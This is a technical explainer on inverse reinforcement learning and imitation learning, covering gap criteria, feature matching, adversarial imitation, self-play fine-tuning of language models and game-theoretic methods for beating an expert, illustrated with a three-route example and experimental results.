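An obvious way to exclude degenerate rewards is to require the expert's policy to be the only optimal one. But any reward that meets this requirement still meets it after we divide it by a million, so rewards arbitrarily close to zero remain. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell instead choose the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Write Q(s, a) for the return from taking action a once in state s and then following the expert's policy. If the expert's action is a₁, they choose the reward that maximizes

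Σₛ [Q(s, a₁) − the highest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|.

The first sum adds up the expert's lead over the next-best action across all states. The second penalizes large rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each reward must also stay within a fixed limit, because doubling all the rewards doubles every lead, and the first sum could otherwise grow without bound.

In the route example there is one decision, so the criterion maximizes the lead of the expert's middle route over the better of the other two. With both weights between −1 and 1 and the penalty set aside, the middle route's lead is −0.3w₁ + 0.4w₂ over the left route and −0.1w₁ − 0.2w₂ over the right. Lowering w₁ increases both leads, so w₁ = −1. Raising w₂ then increases the lead over the left route but reduces the lead over the right, so the smaller lead is greatest when the two are equal, at w₂ = −1/3.

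| Route | True value | Value under weights (−1, −1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.55 | −0.967 |
| Middle (the expert's choice) | 0.60 | −0.800 |
| Right | 0.75 | −0.967 |

The expert now leads by 0.167, the largest lead possible within the limits, and the middle route stays best even if each weight is wrong by 0.2. But the right route, which is truly the best, now ties for last. From the rewards under which the expert is optimal, the criterion selects those that make every alternative look as bad as possible. This solves the problem of trivial rewards but leaves no more room to improve on the expert than before, and in practice it makes the learner more likely to copy the expert.

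As The Gradient explains, the penalty simplifies the reward by pushing it towards being non-zero in only a few states. But if λ is too large, the best reward is again zero everywhere. Doubling the reward doubles both the expert's lead and the penalty, so if the lead is larger, it is worth raising the reward to its limit. If the penalty is larger for every reward, the best choice is zero.

For the routes, the threshold is λ = 0.125. The weights (−1, −1/3) have a total size of 1.333 and give a lead of 0.167, which is 0.125 per unit of size, and no other weights give a larger lead per unit. The learner therefore selects (−1, −1/3) when λ = 0.12 and (0, 0) when λ = 0.13.

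*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) chooses a reward that maximizes the expert's advantage in return over a policy we already believe to be worse, such as one that acts at random. A constant reward gives both policies the same return, so the method avoids it whenever some feasible reward gives the expert a higher return than the other policy. In the paper's experiments, a few runs from the worse policy were enough to obtain a non-degenerate reward.

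This method can still leave ties with particular policies. In the route example, choosing at random scores an average of 0.733 for time saved and 0.533 for safety. The feasible weights that maximize the expert's lead over this average are (−1, 0.5), which lie on the edge of the feasible set. With these weights, the middle and right routes are both worth −0.3, so the learner would take the better route only if its tie-breaking rule happened to pick it.

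Kim and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that makes undemonstrated actions strictly worse than the best available action. They liken this to choosing a reward from the interior of the feasible set, as Lazzati and Metelli do. In the route example, the penalty would break the tie in favour of the expert's route.

A reward that separates policies can also be worse than one that doesn't. Kim and colleagues tested inferred rewards on arithmetic problems that a language model solves by calling tools such as addition and division. They measured how often a reward ranked the correct sequence of calls above one with at most one error, a test on which a constant reward scores 0.5. They fitted a standard method to demonstrators who each knew only one of the five tools, and its rewards averaged 0.323, which means they usually ranked the wrong sequence higher.

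### Equal ratings for unequal policies

Even if a reward clearly separates the expert from everyone else, it may not separate the others from each other. Brown and colleagues prove a proposition about this, adapted from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019). It states that in some environments, an expert is optimal under both the true reward and an inferred one, yet two other policies have equal returns under the inferred reward and vastly different returns under the true one.

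A small example proves this. From a starting state, actions a, b and c lead to three different states, and the expert takes a. The true rewards in those states are 1, −100 and 0, but a learner might infer 1, 0 and 0. The expert is optimal under both, but b and c are equally bad under the inferred reward, although b is actually far worse.

Castro and colleagues wrote their paper in 2011 but published it only in 2019, after Brown asked how to cite the proposition. They illustrated the proposition with a room of 16 by 16 cells, in which the even rows give higher rewards than the odd rows, but this can't be inferred from the optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, with one feature per cell, produced a policy that didn't distinguish between even and odd rows. The rewards it inferred also varied widely, which Castro and colleagues attribute to the algorithm's random initial policy. Castro no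 longer has the code and would not submit the paper for review as it stands, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the proof.

Ng and Russell's gap criterion tends to produce equal ratings like these. It measures the expert's lead over only the next-best action, so maximizing that lead lowers the highest-rated alternative until its rating matches the others or reaches a limit. With rewards between −1 and 1, the criterion would assign a reward of 1 to the expert's state in the small example and −1 to both other states. It also rated the left and right routes equally, at −0.967, although their true values are 0.55 and 0.75.

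Equal ratings do no harm if the expert is optimal and the environment doesn't change, since the learner only has to copy the expert. Brown and colleagues describe two situations in which equal ratings matter. If the environment changes so that action a leads to the disastrous state, the learner has no reason to avoid that action. And if the expert is suboptimal, the learner can infer a reward that fits the expert's mistakes and misses important differences between the alternatives. To beat such an expert, the learner has to know which other policies are better than the expert's. Rankings of demonstrations can supply some of this information, and a strict ranking also rules out constant rewards, under which all policies are equally good.

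## Feature matching: a guarantee of equality with the expert

Feature matching looks for a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert, and it doesn't assume that the expert is optimal. It guarantees only that the learner's return will equal the expert's up to a stated error. This bound applies in both directions, so the learner can't do much worse or much better than the expert.

### A bound in both directions

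Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Then for any allowed weights w,

|return(π) − return(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

Double bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The equality holds because a policy's return is w · μ(π). The first inequality holds because a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have a length of at most 1.

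In the route example, the expert's route is worth 0.60. A learner that matches its features to within 0.05 must earn between 0.55 and 0.65 under the true reward. The right route is worth 0.75, so this learner can't be taking it.

We can also express the limit as a guaranteed improvement, meaning the learner's smallest gain over the expert under any candidate reward. If the candidate set contains all weights of length at most 1, this gain is minus the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows this in terms of costs. Whenever the set contains w, it also contains −w, so any gain under one reward is an equal loss under another. The best guaranteed improvement is therefore zero, and only an exact match achieves it. Matching the expert is the cautious choice for a learner that doesn't know whether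 each feature is good or bad.

### The algorithm, step by step

Abbeel and Ng's learner needs the environment's dynamics, an estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and a way to find the optimal policy for any reward.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Among weights of length at most 1, find those that give the expert the largest lead over the best of the policies found so far. Call this lead the margin.
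3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

After stopping, the learner outputs the mixture of its policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's.

Step 2 is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the learner's policies.

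Suppose the learner in the route example starts with the left route and sets ε = 0.05. The expert's features are (0.6, 0.6).

| Round | Policies found so far | Weights | Margin | Best route under the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | Right |
| 2 | Left, right | (−0.949, −0.316) | 0.158 | Middle |
| 3 | Left, right, middle | None needed | 0 | Stop |

The closest mixture puts all its weight on the middle route, so the learner does what the expert did. The learner found the right route in the first round. That route is truly worth 0.15 more than the expert's, but the final step discards it because its features are too different from the expert's.

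With a looser tolerance of ε = 0.2, the learner would have stopped once it had the left and right routes. The closest mixture would take the left route a quarter of the time and the right route otherwise, giving features of (0.75, 0.65) and a true value of 0.70. This beats the expert by 0.10, but the algorithm treats the difference as error, and a stricter tolerance removes it. The learner also had no reason to expect a gain, because under weights of (−0.5, −0.5) the same mixture would do 0.10 worse than the expert.

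Abbeel and Ng's projection variant avoids the optimization in step 2. It tracks a single point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. In each round, the weights are the vector from this point to the expert's feature expectations, and the margin is that vector's length. The learner finds the optimal policy for those weights, then moves the point along the line toward that policy's feature expectations, stopping where it is closest to the expert's. In the route example, the point moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.65) and then to (0.6, 0.6), so the variant visits the same routes.

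### Where the limit comes from

The argument from the feasible reward set depended on the expert being optimal under the inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't require an optimal expert, and its weights don't always make the expert optimal. In round 1 above, the right route scores 0.22 under the learner's weights, and the expert's route scores 0.12. So the learner has guessed a reward under which another policy beats the expert, and its planner has found that policy.

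The weights only need to give the expert a higher reward than the policies the learner already has. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes them as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the policies found so far. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also separates this use of a reward from inverse reinforcement learning proper, because the reward at each step is neither the true one nor one that explains the expert's behaviour.

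The limit comes instead from the objective of matching the expert. This makes the result stronger than the one for the feasible set, because it covers every allowed reward, including the true one, and holds for experts of any quality. It is also narrower, because it concerns only the policy that the learner outputs. Another policy may be much better under the true reward, as the right route is, but a learner that matches features closely will not choose it. If the expert has a shortfall of 0.15, a learner that matches it to within 0.05 still has a shortfall of at least 0.10.

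The limit on the gap between learner and expert also depends on the features. If the true reward includes something the features miss, worth at most e per step in either direction, the gap can grow by up to 2e/(1 − γ), as with errors in an inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng mention this as a limit on how much worse the learner might do, but the extra gap could equally be in the learner's favour. If the routes also differed in scenery, a learner that matched the expert on time and safety might happen to get a better or worse view than the expert.

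### Choosing a policy before mixing

The two-sided bound applies to the final mixture. Before mixing, the learner has a collection of policies with a weaker guarantee. For every weight vector w of length at most 1, at least one policy πᵢ in the collection satisfies

w · μ(πᵢ) ≥ w · μ_E − ε.

So under the true reward, some policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert or better, with no limit on how much better. In the route example with ε = 0.05, the collection includes the right route, which beats the expert by 0.15, or three times ε.

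The guarantee doesn't identify which policy satisfies the inequality, because that policy may differ for each w. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer examine the policies and pick an acceptable one. The designer needs to examine at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features, because any mixture of the policies has the same feature expectations as some mixture of at most k + 1 of them.

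Someone who looks at the three routes and knows that speed and safety are both good would choose the right one. The improvement would be real, but it would depend on a judgement that the demonstrations did not contain. It would also depend on luck, because if the learner had started with the middle route, it would have matched the expert at once and stopped, leaving the designer no other route to choose.

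### How many rounds and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. If the learner knows the expert's feature expectations exactly, both versions of the algorithm stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(…) leaves out a constant factor. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion until the distance reaches ε. With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, that proportion is only about one part in 8,000, so the worst case is about 33,000 rounds. In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng ran 30.

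The second theorem concerns the number of demonstrations. To reach an error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, or recorded runs. Half the allowed error covers the estimate of the expert's feature expectations, and half covers the distance between the learner and that estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from its true mean, gives the number of runs needed for the first half.

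With the same values and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 20/0.05² = 8,000 and the second is the natural logarithm of 400, about 5.99, so the learner needs about 47,900 trajectories. Returns in this problem lie between −10 and 10, so ε = 0.5 is 5% of the largest possible return. Halving ε would quadruple the number of trajectories. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula because the learner estimates only ten totals.

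The theorem guarantees only that the learner's return is at least the expert's return minus ε. Abbeel and Ng therefore describe the learner's performance as "comparable to or better than that of the expert". But their proof bounds the absolute difference between the two returns, so the learner can beat the expert by at most ε.

### Gridworlds and driving styles

In Abbeel and Ng's 128-by-128 grids, moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Each grid was divided into 64 regions, each with a 10% chance of having a positive reward. When the learner knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, the projection version of the algorithm converged slightly faster than the other version.

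Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations, up to 100,000, and compared their method with three simpler ones. One copied the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the expert took each action there. The feature-matching learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng gave it the list of regions that carried rewards. By comparison, the theorem would require about 400,000 trajectories to guarantee an error of at most 5% of the largest possible return in these grids.

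Abbeel and Ng used the hidden reward to pick the best policy in the learner's collection, and the score in this test was that policy's true return. Even a policy picked this way couldn't outperform the expert, because the expert was already optimal.

In the driving simulator, one of the authors demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The learner imitated all five, and Abbeel and Ng chose each final policy by inspection. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.133 for the learner and 0.117 for the expert. In another style, driving off-road and returning to hit cars in the right lane, it averaged 0.057 for the learner and 0.060 for the expert. If hitting cars were the only aim, the learner would have beaten the expert in the first case and lost in the second. We would expect imperfect matching to produce differences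 in both directions.

### Adversarial imitation

Two policies can match on a few hand-picked features and still behave differently. Ho and Ermon extended matching from features to the whole occupancy measure. They studied the policy that results from inferring a reward and then optimizing it with a maximum-entropy method, which favors policies that act as randomly as the task allows. If the learner may use any reward on states and actions, with no penalty for complicated ones, this policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. It therefore has the expert's return under every possible reward, not only those linear in chosen features.

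Their proof considers the problem of finding the most random policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. A standard way to solve such a problem is to give each requirement a numerical weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. These multipliers are the inferred reward with its sign reversed. The reward for a pair therefore adjusts how often the learner visits it until the visits match the expert's, whether or not those visits are useful.

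Exact matching fails with limited data because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's practical method, generative adversarial imitation learning, instead alternates between training two neural networks. A classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. With an ideal classifier, the policy minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. An optional bonus for randomness can shift this target slightly.

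The classifier has no information about quality. If the learner finds an action better than any the expert took, that action is evidence that the state-action pair came from the learner, and the next policy update makes the action less likely.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they trained on a known cost function. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the expert got 1. On the harder physics tasks, the method almost always scored at least 0.7. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while directly copying the expert's actions never scored above 0.6.

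Later theoretical work has mostly studied how much data a learner needs to match the expert. It usually measures the imitation gap, which is the expert's return minus the learner's. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyses this gap for the average of the policies found during training. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a series of results, most of which give upper limits on the same gap. For their own algorithm, the error falls in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, where N is the number of demonstrations and K the number of practice runs. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under Abbeel and Ng's theorem. However, their error measure includes penalties on the policy and the reward, so the two rates apply to slightly different quantities.

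The imitation gap is negative when the learner does better than the expert, so an upper limit on the gap for a single reward still allows improvement. But adversarial methods limit the gap for every reward in a class. If the class contains the negative of every reward in it, a limit on how far the learner can fall below the expert also limits how far it can rise above.

### Language models trained on demonstrations

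Developers commonly adapt a language model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to make an expert's written responses as probable as possible. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe this as imitating the expert. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of the expert's responses.

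Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, appears more ambitious. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The model writes responses to prompts from the training set. A new version then learns to favour the dataset's responses over the old version's. The process repeats with the new version as the opponent, writing the responses for the next round.

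Chen and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the model's distribution equals that of the data. Under ideal conditions, each round changes the probability of a response from p to a new value proportional to

p × (p_data / p)^(1/λ),

where p_data is its probability in the data and λ controls the size of the step. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the data contain the right one 60% of the time, and λ = 2. A model that is right 20% of the time improves to 38% after one round. But a model that is right 80% of the time drops to 71%, because the update moves it towards the data from either side.

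Over several rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from the starting model's 58.14 to 63.16, with each round adding less than the one before. The training dialogues came from OpenAI's models, and the experiments don't show that the trained model surpassed them. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance, and they propose a changing target as a way past it.

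Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN is a form of adversarial imitation in which the language model also supplies the reward. They note that for some prompts the dataset's response may be worse than the model's own, so the training signal favours the worse response. They bound the implied reward, which makes training more stable but leaves the target unchanged. *SPACE* (2025), another successor to SPIN, has been proven to converge stably to the data distribution.

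Researchers have applied similar ideas to reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell the model's answers from an expert's while the model learns to produce "expert-level answers". *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the matching further. Its critic treats the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the same answer as the expert, so the model isn't penalized for reasoning differently. But the expert's answer is still the standard, so a model that corrects an expert's mistake gets a negative label.

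Joshi and colleagues drop distribution matching because a mathematics problem may have millions of acceptable solutions, and a model needs to write only one of them. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite class of candidates, and don't require an optimal expert. They guarantee that the learner's expected reward is at least the expert's minus ε.

The simplest version of their method assumes that answers are either right or wrong and that the expert is always right. The learner starts by giving every candidate reward a weight of 1, then chooses the answer with the greatest total weight from candidates that score it as right. After seeing the expert's answer, it discards the candidates that score that answer as wrong and doubles the weight of the remaining candidates that score the learner's answer as wrong.

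The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the expert's. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, which the learner never discards. After M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, and it can't exceed the starting total, so a class of 1,024 candidates allows at most ten mistakes. For experts who make errors, Joshi and colleagues adjust the weights less sharply and show that the learner's possible shortfall relative to the expert shrinks with more demonstrations.

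Whether this learner can do much better than an imperfect expert depends on the class of rewards. The learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the expert under every reward in the class. If the class contains 1 − r for every reward r, this guarantee applies to both, so the learner can't do much better than the expert under either, and the two-sided bound holds again. If the class contains only the true reward, the learner can maximize it without watching the expert. It may then beat a poor expert by a wide margin, because it knew the reward before seeing any demonstrations.

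## When improvement over the expert can be guaranteed

If a learner's candidate rewards include both a reward and its negative, the learner can be guaranteed at most to match the expert. Syed and Schapire narrowed the candidates by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. Their learner is then guaranteed to beat some experts, even without the features' weights or any assumption about the expert's skill.

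### A game against the worst reward

The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ to maximize its return minus the expert's, while an adversary chooses weights w from the candidate set W to minimize this payoff. Nobody is really choosing the reward to spite the learner. The adversary is just a way to calculate the worst case, and the value of the game is the largest improvement that any policy can guarantee:

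v* = max over ψ of min over w in W of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

In Syed and Schapire's version, W contains all weight vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. The designer therefore has to define each feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. For example, the designer must reverse the sign of a feature that increases with the number of crashes (Syed, 2010, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*).

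The learner moves first in this formula, which looks like a disadvantage because the adversary can respond to its policy. But von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the order makes no difference here. The theorem applies because the payoff is linear in each player's choice and both choose from compact convex sets. (A compact set is closed and bounded, and a convex set contains every average of its members.) So we can swap the two operations:

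v* = min over w in W of max over ψ of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E].

Now the weights are fixed before the learner chooses a policy, so the learner can choose the best one for those weights. That policy earns at least as much reward as the expert, so v* is never negative. Syed and Schapire also note that v* is positive if some policy has more of every feature than the expert.

### Deriving the exact condition

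The swapped formula also gives an exact condition, by a derivation that goes a step further than Syed and Schapire's paper. For fixed weights, the inner maximum is the best achievable return minus the expert's return, which is the expert's shortfall. Therefore

v* = the expert's smallest shortfall under any reward in W.

If some reward in W makes the expert optimal, the smallest shortfall is zero, and so is v*. Otherwise, every shortfall is positive. The smallest is then positive too, because the shortfall varies continuously with the weights and W is compact, so some reward in W attains the minimum. Therefore, for a compact convex candidate set, the learner can guarantee an improvement if and only if no reward in the set makes the expert optimal.

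Classical inverse reinforcement learning fails this condition because every reward in its candidate set makes the expert optimal. Even one such reward is enough to reduce the guarantee to zero, and the zero reward and any other degenerate reward always make the expert optimal. Kim and colleagues, for example, build candidate sets from upper limits on each expert's shortfall. Every expert has zero shortfall under a constant reward, so a constant reward satisfies any such limit. These sets therefore cannot guarantee improvement until further constraints exclude constant rewards.

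Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, derive the same quantity differently, using costs instead of rewards. They show that if some costs in the set make the expert optimal, the adversary's optimal choices in the game are exactly those costs. For suboptimal experts, they add a term for prior beliefs about the cost. Without that term, the value of their problem is the expert's smallest shortfall over the set.

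### The three routes again

We saw earlier that no candidate reward makes the traveller's middle route optimal if time saved and safety are both known to be good and their weights sum to one. The learner can therefore guarantee an improvement over that route.

The right route beats the middle one by 0.1 on time and 0.2 on safety. The adversary's best response is to put all the weight on time, so the right route alone guarantees an improvement of at least 0.1.

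Mixing the two routes guarantees a slightly larger lead over the expert. If the learner takes the left route with probability λ and the right route otherwise, it leads by 0.1 + 0.2λ on time and 0.2 − 0.6λ on safety. The smaller of these leads is greatest when the two are equal, at λ = 1/8, where both are 0.125. The learner's overall lead is a weighted average of the two, so it is 0.125 whatever weights the adversary chooses.

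We can check this from the adversary's side. With weights (0.75, 0.25), the left and right routes are each worth 0.725 and the middle is worth 0.6, so the expert's shortfall is 0.125. No other weights in the set make the shortfall smaller.

The mixture has the best guarantee, but it isn't the best policy under the true reward. With true weights of (0.5, 0.5), the mixture has a value of 0.725 and the right route has a value of 0.75. The learner loses 0.025 by guarding against weights that turn out not to be the true ones.

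The condition requires a convex set because knowing that the expert is suboptimal is not enough for a guarantee. Suppose the candidate set contained only the weights (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the traveller wants to be slow and we don't know whether danger is good or bad. The traveller's choice of the middle route is a mistake in either case, since the right route beats it by 0.1 under (−1, 1) and the left route beats it by 0.1 under (−1, −1). But the right route loses to the middle by 0.3 under (−1, −1), the left loses to it by 0.7 under (−1, 1), and no mixture of routes beats the middle under both. The middle route is optimal under the average of the two rewards, (−1, 0). A policy's worst case over a set of rewards is the same as its worst case over all their averages, so if the set isn't convex, we have to apply the condition to the averages as well.

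### Solving the game

With many features and states, we can't list every policy and solve the game by hand. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm that Freund and Schapire developed for playing large games. The algorithm needs the same subroutines as Abbeel and Ng's method.

1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Scale the weights so that they sum to one, and find the optimal policy for the resulting reward.
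3. Compute how far this policy leads or trails the expert on each feature, and rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power of its rescaled lead, where β is a fixed number below 1. The features on which the learner leads by most lose the largest share of their weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then output the mixed policy that picks one of the T policies with equal probability.

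In the route example, the weights start equal and the right route is best. Its lead is smaller on time than on safety, so weight shifts slowly towards time. Once time has more than three quarters of the weight, the left route becomes best. It leads on time by 0.3 but trails on safety by 0.4, a gap of 0.7 compared with 0.1 for the right route. One round on the left route therefore undoes the shift in weight from seven rounds on the right. In the long run the learner takes the left route in one round out of eight, which is the mixture we found above.

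With enough rounds and demonstrations, the learner's true return is, with high probability, at least the expert's return plus v* minus a chosen error ε. Unlike the bound for feature matching, this guarantee sets no upper limit on the learner's return. The algorithm also needs fewer rounds when there are many features, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, k. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's bound, but multiplies it by about 187 in Abbeel and Ng's bound with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5.

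When the environment is small enough to write out in full, a linear program can solve the game directly. Syed describes a version that searches over occupancy measures for the policy whose smallest lead over the expert on any feature is as large as possible. Only the smallest lead matters because the adversary's best response is always to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest.

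The learner's best policy depends on the choice of units. If we measured time saved in units half as large, the time scores would double. The right route would then lead by 0.2 on both features, and the learner should take it every time instead of seven times out of eight. Syed makes the same point about measuring speed in kilometres or miles per hour. But changing units cannot affect whether an improvement is possible, because a policy with more of every feature than the expert has more in any units.

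### Features whose sign is unknown

When a designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative, so that the adversary can reward either one. They observe that doing this for every feature forces the value of the game to zero and makes the learner mimic the expert.

The condition shows why, and it also implies that one such pair is enough. If the adversary puts half the weight on a feature and half on its negative, the two cancel, leaving a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, including the expert's, so v* is zero. Syed proves that the learner must then match the expert exactly on that feature. Otherwise the adversary could make the learner do worse than the expert by putting all the weight on the negative if the learner had more of the feature, or on the feature itself if the learner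 had less.

Even when the best guaranteed improvement is zero, the learner may have a better option than copying the expert. Suppose we know that saving time is good but not whether safety is. The learner then has to match the expert's safety score of 0.6, which it can do by taking the left route a third of the time and the right route otherwise. This mixture scores 0.767 on time, compared with the expert's 0.6, so it beats the expert under any reward that gives time a positive weight and ties when time has no weight. Its guaranteed improvement is still zero, because the adversary can put all the weight on safety. Copying the expert also guarantees zero, so the learner can't use the value of the game to choose between the two policies.

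If both signs are unknown, the learner has to match both of the expert's scores and can guarantee only that it does as well as the expert. The candidate set then includes the weights (−1, 0), which make the middle route optimal.

### Good and bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, a feature-matching method, in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The three features measured speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and higher values were better for each. One expert drove at top speed without trying to avoid other cars. The other drove as slowly as possible, deliberately hitting cars and leaving the road.

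| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, after the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-playing algorithm, after the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, after the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-playing algorithm, after the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
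| Game-playing algorithm, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied both experts' behavior, including the bad expert's collisions and off-road driving. After watching the same bad expert, the game-playing algorithm drove faster, hit nothing and stayed on the road. It did better on all three features, so it beat this expert under every reward in the candidate set.

The last row is for a version of the game in which the learner has no demonstrations and maximizes its own worst-case return. It drove just as well as the learner that had watched the bad expert, so the improvement came from the signs of the features, and the demonstrations served only as a standard for comparison. In the route example, too, a learner with no expert would choose the mixture with 1/8 left, because it has the highest minimum score.

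The fast expert influenced the learner. As Syed explains, the learner couldn't slow down to avoid every collision, because the true reward might depend on speed alone. The fast expert would then be optimal, so the guaranteed improvement is zero. The learner still halved the collisions, which is an improvement under any reward that gives them some weight. But someone who cared mostly about collisions would prefer the policy learned with no expert.

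Syed later tested three experts, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two. Under this condition, nobody can guarantee an improvement over any of them. When the reward depended only on each expert's best feature, the learner matched all three experts. Syed then averaged the returns over 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Expert | Expert's average return | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
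|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fastest | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids all collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Never leaves the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both algorithms have the same theoretical guarantee, but multiplicative weights gained more in every case. Several policies can share the best worst case, and the linear program may return any of them. Syed speculates that multiplicative weights does better because it tends to find policies that also raise the second-smallest lead, then the third, and so on. These gains are averages over random weights, so they show what is likely if all weights are equally plausible. Under a particular true reward, the learner could still only match the expert.

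### Beating each demonstration

The game's guarantee holds only on average. The mixture of routes beats the traveller by an average of 0.125 on each feature, but one day in eight it takes the left route and is less safe than the traveller. Beating the average demonstration is also a weak standard when demonstrations vary in quality, because the learner can still do worse than the good ones.

In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) aim to beat every demonstration separately. They describe behaviour by cost features, where lower is better. A run Pareto dominates a demonstration if it is no higher on any cost feature. Its total weighted cost is then no higher than the demonstration's under any non-negative weights, even if each demonstration came from a person with different weights. They measure how superhuman behaviour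 is by the share of human demonstrations it dominates, so a score of 78% means that it dominates 78 out of 100.

Often no run dominates every demonstration, so they minimize a measure of how far a run falls short, which they call subdominance. For each cost feature k, it is

max(0, α_k × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + β_k),

where α_k sets how much the feature counts and β_k is a margin by which the learner should win. One version adds these amounts over the features. Suppose a demonstration has costs of 4 and 6, the learner's run has costs of 3 and 7, and every α and β is 1. The first feature contributes 0, because the learner wins by the full margin. The second contributes 7 − 6 + 1 = 2, so the subdominance is 2.

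Ziebart and colleagues prove that without the margin, this sum is the most by which the learner can do worse than the demonstration when each weight can be anything from 0 to α_k. As in the game, an adversary chooses the weights, but here it can choose new ones for every demonstration. The margin also prevents a degenerate solution in training. Their method adjusts the α values as it trains, so without a margin it could reduce the subdominance to zero by setting them all to zero. With a margin, doing so would leave a subdominance of β_k on every feature.

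Bad demonstrations have little influence on this method because the learner soon beats them by the full margin. Only the demonstrations it hasn't beaten by that margin, called support vectors, affect what it learns. Their number also limits how often the learner will fail to dominate new demonstrations. If 15 of 100 training demonstrations are support vectors, the learner should dominate at least 85% of new ones from the same population, on average over training sets. This bound holds when the subdominance includes only the worst feature, but when it sums over features, the bound applies to each feature separately.

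Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a target, using recordings of 20 people who each did 300 pointing tasks. The costs were totals of squared distance, speed and acceleration, measured along the line to the target and across it. The learned movements dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the average features of the demonstrations. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the maximum-entropy method's training data raised its figure to at most 72%.

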